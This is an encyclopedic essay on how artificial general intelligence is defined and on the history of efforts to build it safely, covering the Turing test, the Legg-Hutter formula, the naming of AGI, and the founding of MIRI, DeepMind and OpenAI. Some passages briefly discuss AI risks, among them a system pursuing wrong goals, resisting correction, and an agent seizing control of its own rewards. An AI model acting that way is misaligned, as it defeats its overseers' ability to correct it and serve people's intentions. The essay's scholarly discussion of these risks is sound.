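# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, and the goal of building it safely

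## What the definition says, and what the goal of safety adds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can learn and perform every kind of task at least as well as humans. A narrow AI, by contrast, is a system competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess engine or a spam filter. Several companies have said they intend to build AGI, and most of them add that they intend to do so safely. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system qualifies.

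That disagreement is partly about the systems, and a good deal of it is about the definition. *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence*, an overview from the American think tank Brookings, lists several competing definitions and notes that none is formally recognized. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The common definition also leaves these choices unstated, along with several others.

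### The definition, phrase by phrase

The word "software" is open to interpretation because people rarely use an AI model on its own. They use it inside a harness, the surrounding software that controls what the model can see, remember and do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recommend testing the whole system, since developers often keep its inner workings private and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that the score then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For example, a system that looks up historical dates on the internet demonstrates search rather than memory. At a minimum, they recommend giving the human comparison group the same tools.

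Software has no body, so the first word also raises the question of physical work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, say that physical skill widens a system's range but isn't required for AGI. By contrast, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Leaving out physical work makes the definition easier to meet and test, but it also removes cooking, nursing and bricklaying from a list that supposedly runs "across the board".

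"Learn" and "perform" are separate conditions. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the published definitions partly on this point. Some definitions require a system that can do tasks out of the box, and others require one that can learn to do them. The second ability, skill acquisition, means learning a new task from limited experience. After training, many current models learn only within a session, from what the user provides. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) asks whether learning within a session counts, and adds that a system with broad enough training could appear to learn when it isn't learning. Burnell and colleagues want new knowledge and skills to last. Morris and colleagues make learning new skills a condition of AGI because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance.

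The common wording omits performance thresholds such as reliability, cost and autonomy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes reliability in his own definition. It matters more than a single test score suggests, because a system that gets each step of a job right 99 times in 100 will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 times in 100, if its errors are independent and nothing catches them. The surveys of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites include cost, setting the bar at machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that matches a lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee would fail. OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes autonomy part of the definition, but Aguilera Briones observes that popular definitions don't mention it, so a judge cannot tell whether work done under constant human prompting should count. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy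 separately from capability, because greater ability makes more independence possible but designers decide how much to grant.

"At least as well as humans" needs a human baseline, a group of people to compare the system with. Most adults cannot read a contract in Finnish, so a program that knows a little Finnish reads it better than the median adult but worse than any Finnish translator. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the usual human-level definition but adopts a stricter one for its own use, which requires automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects.

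Comparing an AI system with experts requires a numerical measure of expert performance. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge what research to do, at least two experts attempt each task within the same limits of time and computing power, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. This sets the bar above typical expert performance, since a system exactly as good as a typical expert would beat the better of two experts only one time in three. The experts also have an AI model to write their code, so the baseline does not measure unaided human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, requires developers to state how many people took part and what qualifications they had, because small samples give noisy baselines.

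The last phrase, "across tasks", is perhaps the hardest to pin down. *Learning to Play* (2026), on games and machine learning, gives the strict version, which is any intellectual task that a human can perform. METR's "vast majority" is looser, and "most" is looser still. Under any of these versions, someone has to list the tasks, and "answering email" can count as one task or ten. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more radically that there is no canonical distribution of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of resources, so "human-level" amounts to a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. This goes too far for practical purposes, because the comparison becomes measurable once someone fixes a list of tasks, a set of weights and a budget. But the argument does show that these are choices, and that different people can make them differently in good faith.

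Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general" because humans are good at what they evolved to do and poor at much else. Even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, superb by human standards, is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data; Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite amounts of each. This exchange matters less to the common definition than its heat suggests, because that definition requires only human breadth, however limited that may be. But the objection does weaken any inference that a system as broad as a human could do anything.

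### One system, several verdicts

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 100 tasks make up all the paid work in an economy. A system beats the median worker on 80 of them, which account for 55% of all wages. On 30 tasks it also beats the experts.

| Reading of the definition | What the system needs | What it has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | Better than the median worker on more than 50 tasks | 80 tasks | AGI |
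| Most paid work | Better than the median worker on tasks with more than half of wages | 55% of wages | AGI, narrowly |
| All tasks | Better than the median worker on all 100 tasks | 80 tasks | Not AGI |
| Expert level | Better than experts on more than 50 tasks | 30 tasks | Not AGI |

The system is the same in every row. It can do 80% of the tasks, but they account for only 55% of wages because it is good at the lower-paid work. Each of the 80 tasks it can do accounts for about 0.7% of wages on average, while each of the other 20 accounts for 2.25%.

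Small changes in the conditions change the verdicts again. Morris and colleagues don't name the share of tasks that a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%. If the threshold is 90%, this system fails, because it passes only 80 of 100 tasks. But if 12 of its 20 failures are physical tasks that account for 25% of wages, and physical work is excluded, the system passes 80 of 88 tasks, or 91%, and its share of the wages counted rises from 55% to 73%. If physical work is kept but the system must also cost no more than the worker, and it costs more on 35 of the 80 tasks it passes, only 45 successes remain, too few to meet even a "most tasks" threshold.

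The result of a test of learning also depends on whether the skill must last. Suppose the system and a group of workers take on a 101st task, the claims procedure of an insurance company founded last week. The workers study the manual and practise for 20 hours, after which the median worker settles 85 claims in 100 correctly, and 80 in 100 a month later. The system reads the manual and settles 90 in 100 correctly the same day, but only 10 in 100 a month later, in a new session without the manual. It passes if learning within a session is enough and fails if the skill must last, though it may still pass if the harness lets it keep notes. A fair test of learning needs many unfamiliar tasks of different kinds, not just one.

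Verdicts on real systems differ by definition in much the same way. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under the main families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported only under performance-based definitions. It was not supported under definitions based on skill acquisition, a psychological profile of abilities or graded levels of capability, and it could not be judged under economic definitions because there was too little evidence about the replacement of workers. Because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, the result illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

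### Narrow AI, superintelligence and consciousness

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, not how well it does each one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms the world's top scientists at that one task but is still narrow AI. The border between narrow and general need not be sharp. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the two categories with five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The system in the example could be 80 separate programs behind one menu and still get the same scores on the 100 tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* notes that such an ensemble is not obviously general intelligence. Performance on unfamiliar tasks would be better evidence, since nobody could have added programs for them beforehand.

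Superintelligence, the level beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence above large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For a sense of scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify a date because the human standard would otherwise rise as tools improved, and humans who could build and use a superintelligence would match one by definition. Morris and colleagues set a lower bar for superintelligence, which is that a system outperforms every individual human on a wide range of tasks.

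On either account, a system could be AGI without being superintelligent, but it would hardly resemble an average person. Current models are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Genewein and colleagues expect that by the time such a system reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks, it will already be superhuman on many.

The common definition of AGI concerns what a system can learn and do, not whether it is conscious. Two systems with identical abilities are both AGI or neither is, even if only one of them is conscious. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and some writers have since used the same phrase for AGI, which can cause confusion. Morris and colleagues argue that it is practical to leave consciousness out of the definition because scientists have no agreed method for telling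 whether a machine is conscious.

### What "first" and "safely" mean

Whether a developer is first to reach AGI depends partly on its rivals. Barring a tie, only one developer can be first, and a developer can become first without changing anything if a rival is delayed. It also depends on the definition. The owner of the 100-task system has already reached AGI under the "most tasks" reading, but under the expert reading nobody has, and another developer may get there first.

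Safety is a property of how developers build and deploy a system and of how it behaves. Every developer could achieve it, or none. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, break the technical problem into parts, among them:

- value specification, or getting the system to work towards the right goals;
- reliability, which here means that the system keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it;
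- corrigibility, or the system's cooperation when people try to correct a mistake in its design;
- security against attackers and hostile environments.

The first two belong to what researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A malicious user can still do great harm with a perfectly obedient system, so METR lists malicious use alongside malfunctions and systemic risks.

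None of this follows from the definition of AGI. Two laboratories could run copies of the 100-task system. One could limit what the system can reach and keep a tested way to stop it, while the other could connect it to a power grid and let anyone give it orders. Both copies would score 80, 55 and 30. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction between what a system can do and what it will tend to do, and they mostly do not measure the second.

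Intelligence does not guarantee that a system will work out what is worth doing, or that it will be safe. Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. A brilliant system could, for example, devote itself to computing the digits of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how often training will produce bad goals. Capability also raises the stakes, because when two agents want incompatible things, the more capable one will typically get its way. However, a more competent system makes fewer plain errors, and Morris and colleagues expect the risk from such errors to shrink at higher levels of capability even as other risks grow.

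Rank and safety can therefore combine in four ways. A developer may be first with a safe system, which is what a laboratory hopes for when it wants both. It may be first with an unsafe system, in which case nobody has earlier experience with AGI to draw on. It may come later with a safe system. Or it may come later with an unsafe one, a case that is easy to overlook. A careful leader does not by itself prevent a careless follower from building a system that causes harm.

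Someone who cares about safety might want to be first because a leader can study the most capable systems before others have them, and can use its lead to run tests without losing its place. It may also gain influence over the rules that others must follow. If the nearest rival is reckless, getting there first may look like a safety measure. Governments are tempted to reason in the same way because, as Morris and colleagues mention, the first nation to achieve superintelligence might have a substantial geopolitical or military advantage. Morris and colleagues list this advantage as a source of risk.

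The opposing argument is that every competitor can see itself as the careful one. If they all do, each has a reason to hurry, and testing is an obvious place to save time. Competition can also affect what gets built. Everitt and colleagues discuss the hope of keeping AI systems as specialised tools without long-term plans of their own, but suggest that developers may be unable to resist building more general and independent systems when several organisations are competing for the benefits.

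How long a laboratory can spend on testing and still finish first depends on the size of its lead and how that lead changes. A laboratory twelve months ahead could test for six months and still be first. But if its visible progress spurs the nearest rival to finish eight months sooner, its lead shrinks to four months, and it would lose first place by testing for six.

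## 1950 to 2009: human-level machines, the name AGI, and a formula for general intelligence

Researchers wanted to give machines the full range of human mental abilities about fifty years before anyone called such a machine AGI. They disagreed early on about how to recognise success. Some proposed testing a machine's conversation, others proposed testing its work, and a later group tried to avoid using humans as the standard.

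### Conversation and work as tests

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced it with an imitation game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Most later versions ask a judge to tell a machine from a person, which is what people now usually mean by the Turing test. Turing had already described a restricted form of the test in an earlier paper, "Intelligent Machinery", according to Copeland (2004) in *The Essential Turing*.

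Typed messages hid the participants' looks and voices from the interrogator, who could ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem and, when asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, takes half a minute to give an answer that is 100 too small. Turing may have intended the error to make the respondent seem human.

He had a technical reason to expect such breadth from one machine. A digital computer is universal, which means that with enough memory and speed, and a suitable program, it can do whatever any other digital computer can do. A new task therefore needs only a new program. The definition of AGI requires more than this, since a person may have to write each program, whereas an AGI would learn the task itself.

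Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a computer might similarly be able to think yet fail to pass for a man. Turing replied that this objection doesn't matter if a machine plays the game well anyway. The test is therefore informative mainly when a machine passes.

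The result also depends on the judges. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, mention a contest in which judges mistook a human for a machine. One judge explained that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Legg and Hutter add that a contestant does better by faking typing errors and hiding its skill at arithmetic, so the test rewards acting human as much as being intelligent.

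Five years after Turing's paper, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, held in 1956, and gave the field the name "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that used language, formed concepts and improved themselves, and they hoped to make a significant advance in one or more of these areas that summer.

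Herbert Simon, who took part in the workshop, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. His standard was work rather than conversation, and it was extremely broad, since "any work" includes physical labour. No such machine existed when his deadline passed in 1985.

### Narrow success and the moving standard

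By then most of the field had shifted from programs with general problem-solving abilities to "performance programs", each highly competent in a limited area of expertise (Nilsson, 1995, *Eye on the Prize*). The shift made practical sense, because a program for a single task is easier to specify, test and sell. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early researchers, thought in 1995 that interest in general programs was about to revive. He expected them to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

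Many researchers had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to do certain hard things, and chess was their favourite example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, collected several statements of this view in *What is AGI?* (2013). In 1958 Allen Newell, Simon and a colleague suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess.

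The same had already happened to arithmetic. Legg and Hutter note that people once regarded memory and calculation as hallmarks of human intelligence, but stopped once machines could do both easily. Driverless cars are a later case. The MIRI post admits that its author might have taken one in the 1960s as a sign that AGI had arrived, because he had not imagined that Google would make the problem easier by mapping almost every road in advance.

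AI researchers sometimes complain that any task stops counting as intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. They have a point, since anyone can find a reason to discount a success afterwards, but in the case of chess the change of view was reasonable. Skill at chess had seemed good evidence of wider ability because people who play well can also do many other things, and Deep Blue played well without that wider ability. As Legg and Hutter observe, Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Newell and his colleagues had considered this possibility. They wrote that there might be some trick as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw no such trick coming.

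Conversing like a human, like playing chess, may turn out not to require general intelligence. In one briefing, METR cites Jones and Bergen's 2025 paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* and describes AGI as hypothetical.

One way to avoid the problem is to test so many tasks that no single trick could cover them. Nilsson did this with the "employment test" in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He proposed to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces a sample of jobs from his article, including paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. They range from jobs that need years of training to jobs open to almost anyone. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and he answered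 that humans do all of those things.

The answer is fair only if "humans" means the whole workforce, since no individual does all of those jobs. MIRI accepts that this makes the test somewhat unfair, but argues that an AGI with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train itself for each job in turn. To make the test usable, MIRI suggests a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving tests for a lorry licence.

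Nilsson also changed the condition for success. He first wrote that programs must be able to do the jobs. He later specified that employers need not have actually automated them, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had.

Because the test measures a fraction of job titles, it counts "geographer" and "retail salesperson" equally, although far more people work in shops. Like the 100-task example, it also does not distinguish a general system from a bundle of separate programs, even though Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs.

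### Where the name came from

By the 1990s, "AI" covered so much specialised software that people who still wanted machines with the breadth of human intelligence needed another term. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He argued that AGI and machines able to build things molecule by molecule had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans for a "revolution in military affairs". He contrasted nuclear weapons, which had produced a strategic stalemate, with manufacturing based on self-replicating systems.

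Gubrud's definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be. METR quotes the definition with the words "industrial or military". Burnell and colleagues omit those words, which makes it look more like a general definition of intelligence than it was, because Gubrud wanted to know when machines could replace people in factories and armies.

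Few AI researchers noticed the paper, and the term entered the field by another route. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later write *Universal Intelligence* with Marcus Hutter, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but preferred it to the alternatives.

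Goertzel rejected "strong AI" partly because Searle had used the phrase differently, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people who had built existing systems. The new name had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure. Even so, he had much the same doubts about the word "general" that Goldfeder and colleagues raised later.

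The participants disagree about dates. Goertzel places Legg's suggestion in "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and say that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Neither account reproduces the email, so the date can only be narrowed to 2001 or 2002. Goertzel has also said that another researcher, Peter Voss, may believe that he invented the term. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but Springer published it in 2007. He also recalls meeting Gubrud at the "Second AGI Conference in 2010". The first conference was in Memphis in March 2008, and the second was just outside Washington in March 2009. Gubrud worked near Washington, so 2009 is probably right.

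The 2007 book defined AGI quite differently from Gubrud. Burnell and colleagues quote its description of systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, which can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when their makers built them. The definition does not compare these systems with humans, so a system could meet it without being able to replace a factory worker. A machine that did every existing job but could learn nothing new would fail the book's definition, though it would come close to meeting Gubrud's. The term therefore had two meanings almost from the beginning, one about replacing people and the other about solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones.

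### The Legg-Hutter formula

The book's definition also left "variety" vague. The same year the book appeared, Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that defines variety without relying on judgement. They collected dozens of informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one idea, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of this idea mathematically.

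An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins while the agent guesses the number of heads and wins a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and change its guess. The measure adds up rewards over the whole run, so an agent scores higher if it learns, especially if it learns quickly.

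The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, described by the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
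- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

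Some weighting is unavoidable because E contains infinitely many environments, which cannot all have an equal share of a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, produces the same four numbers and then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

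To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist earns the maximum reward in A and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.4 in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
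| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The specialist wins, although it can do only one thing. To beat it, the generalist would need to earn more than 0.57 in every environment. But if the specialist's one skill were in environment C, it would score only 0.125 and lose.

Deep Blue resembles a specialist in environment C. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so the game carries little weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, because that agent earns a little reward in a huge number of environments. AIXI, a theoretical design of Hutter's that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

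The measure covers every computable environment, but it combines generality and skill in a single score. An agent could get the same score by doing very well in a few heavily weighted environments or moderately well in many. Goertzel later proposed a formal definition of generality that is separate from the degree of intelligence.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a practical test. They compare their measure to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern. No one can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but if randomness were defined as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all. They think researchers should keep the ideal definition and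 develop better practical tests.

To build such a test, a tester can generate environments at random, score an agent in each and weight the results, using a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test from letter series, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and given it to people. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype and used it to compare several artificial agents. But testing on a finite sample of environments brings back some problems that the ideal measure avoids. For instance, if the tester works through the environments in a predictable order, an agent can learn the order instead of the tasks.

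The choice of reference machine is a harder problem. Programming languages differ in what they make easy to express, so an environment with a short description on one machine may need a longer one on another. Suppose a different reference machine gives A in the example a complexity of 3 bits and C a complexity of 1 bit. The specialist's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.35, so the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

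One universal machine can imitate another by using a translating program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. But even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter concede that this can change how agents rank. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines and expect the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), however, Hutter and Jan Leike concluded that scores on the measure are entirely subjective, because they depend on the choice of reference machine.

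Others doubt that simplicity should matter so much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter can answer that some preference is necessary, since an agent that considers every possible world equally likely has no reason to expect the future to resemble the past. This argument justifies giving some environments more weight than others, but it doesn't justify the particular weights they chose.

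They also disagree with Goertzel and others who define intelligence as achieving goals with limited resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. For the same reason, they accept an agent that succeeds by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. Some definitions of AGI, by contrast, do include cost.

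An agent with a high score on this measure is good at obtaining whatever its environment rewards, whether or not anyone should want it. Legg and Hutter recognise that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would place the rewards in a separate goal system, outside the agent's control.

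Legg and Hutter's formula has no human baseline, which is its most important omission for the common definition of AGI. They left it out deliberately because they wanted an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which compares a person with other people. An absolute scale would still work if some machines were many orders of magnitude better than others. The formula can therefore rank two agents, but it does not show whether either is as capable as a human. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would come on the scale. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but suspect that a brain specialised for human senses might not score much higher overall than some learning algorithms.

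Researchers could fill the gap by testing people and machines in the same sample of environments and using the human scores as a threshold. Even then, the weights would depend on the length of computer programs, not on what people need done. A machine could pass the threshold by mastering thousands of tiny abstract games and still be unable to do the work of Nilsson's paralegal or dishwasher.

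## 2000 to 2017: the first organisations founded to build AGI, and the argument about who should get there first

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't specify what goals an intelligent machine should have. People who meant to build one had to choose those goals and decide whether they trusted anyone else to choose them. One of the first groups to try building such a machine was initially more interested in speed than in these questions.

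### How safety joined the goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became MIRI, which now describes the original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) had described the route a few months earlier. Programmers would write a "seed AI", which would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of an intelligence greater than a human's.

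This plan leaves the most important decision to the machine, which makes sense only if greater intelligence brings better values. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. MIRI says it turned towards alignment research in the same years.

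The institute's early documents show a less clear-cut change. Its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals. The institute presumably filled in the first form after the year had ended, so it doesn't settle what the founders intended in July 2000. In 2001 the institute still planned to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first such AI itself, though it had also begun urging other projects to make their AI Friendly, according to a notice published that year by the Foresight Institute. That June, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need.

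At this stage, the institute planned to build safety into its machine and did not see safety as a reason to wait. It later argued that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because the benefits and competitive advantages of AI were too great, and that promoting benevolent AI was a better way to reduce the danger. The institute, now called MIRI, has since reversed this position. It now expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone has.

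Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That August, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference the Singularity Institute had co-founded. He began to say he would discuss approaches to building AGI, but stalled before the word "AGI", according to a profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers.

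Google bought DeepMind in 2014 (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). Press reports at the time said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, and later accounts said it had also agreed to ban military uses of DeepMind's technology. Such conditions limit how an owner may use a system but do not make the system itself safe. Google did not announce the board's members, so outsiders could not judge how much power the board had.

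### OpenAI and the founders' emails

The sale gave DeepMind's researchers the backing of one of the richest companies in the world. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, with a non-profit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, includes it.

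A month later Altman proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He suggested that a group of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. In a November email, which OpenAI (2024) has also published, he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Like the reported conditions of the DeepMind sale, the bylaw concerned the use of a finished technology.

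OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. The announcement, which Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, describes "human-level AI" that would match people at virtually every intellectual task, though it doesn't use the term AGI. The founders wrote that when such AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

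OpenAI's original 2015 announcement used the word "safely" once, in saying that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted this wording the next day. In the version on OpenAI's website in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2015), the phrase ends at "as possible", without "safely". The omission matters because the word limited how widely OpenAI would share AI, though it did not promise that the AI itself would be safe.

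On an undated page from its early years, OpenAI gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The page probably dates from the second half of 2017, because it mentions a full-time staff of 60 and, according to an internal email, OpenAI had 55 in July of that year.

Sharing research had already come into conflict with safety. In December 2015 OpenAI told the public that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. A month later a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court documents, warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied by discussing a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself extremely quickly. If that could happen, and if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, he thought publishing everything would help an unscrupulous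 group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

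### The argument for being first

The founders never wrote out their argument in full, but the emails and announcements supply its parts:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape what happens next.
3. We would be more careful than the others who might be first.
4. Therefore we should try to lead.

The first premise is plausible if it means that somebody will build AGI eventually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. One organisation's abstention would hardly have stopped them all. But the date still matters, because safety research needs time. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that AGI would need somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware, so few of the 72 programmes could have afforded to build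 it first. A few rich organisations could agree on restraint more easily than 72 could. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

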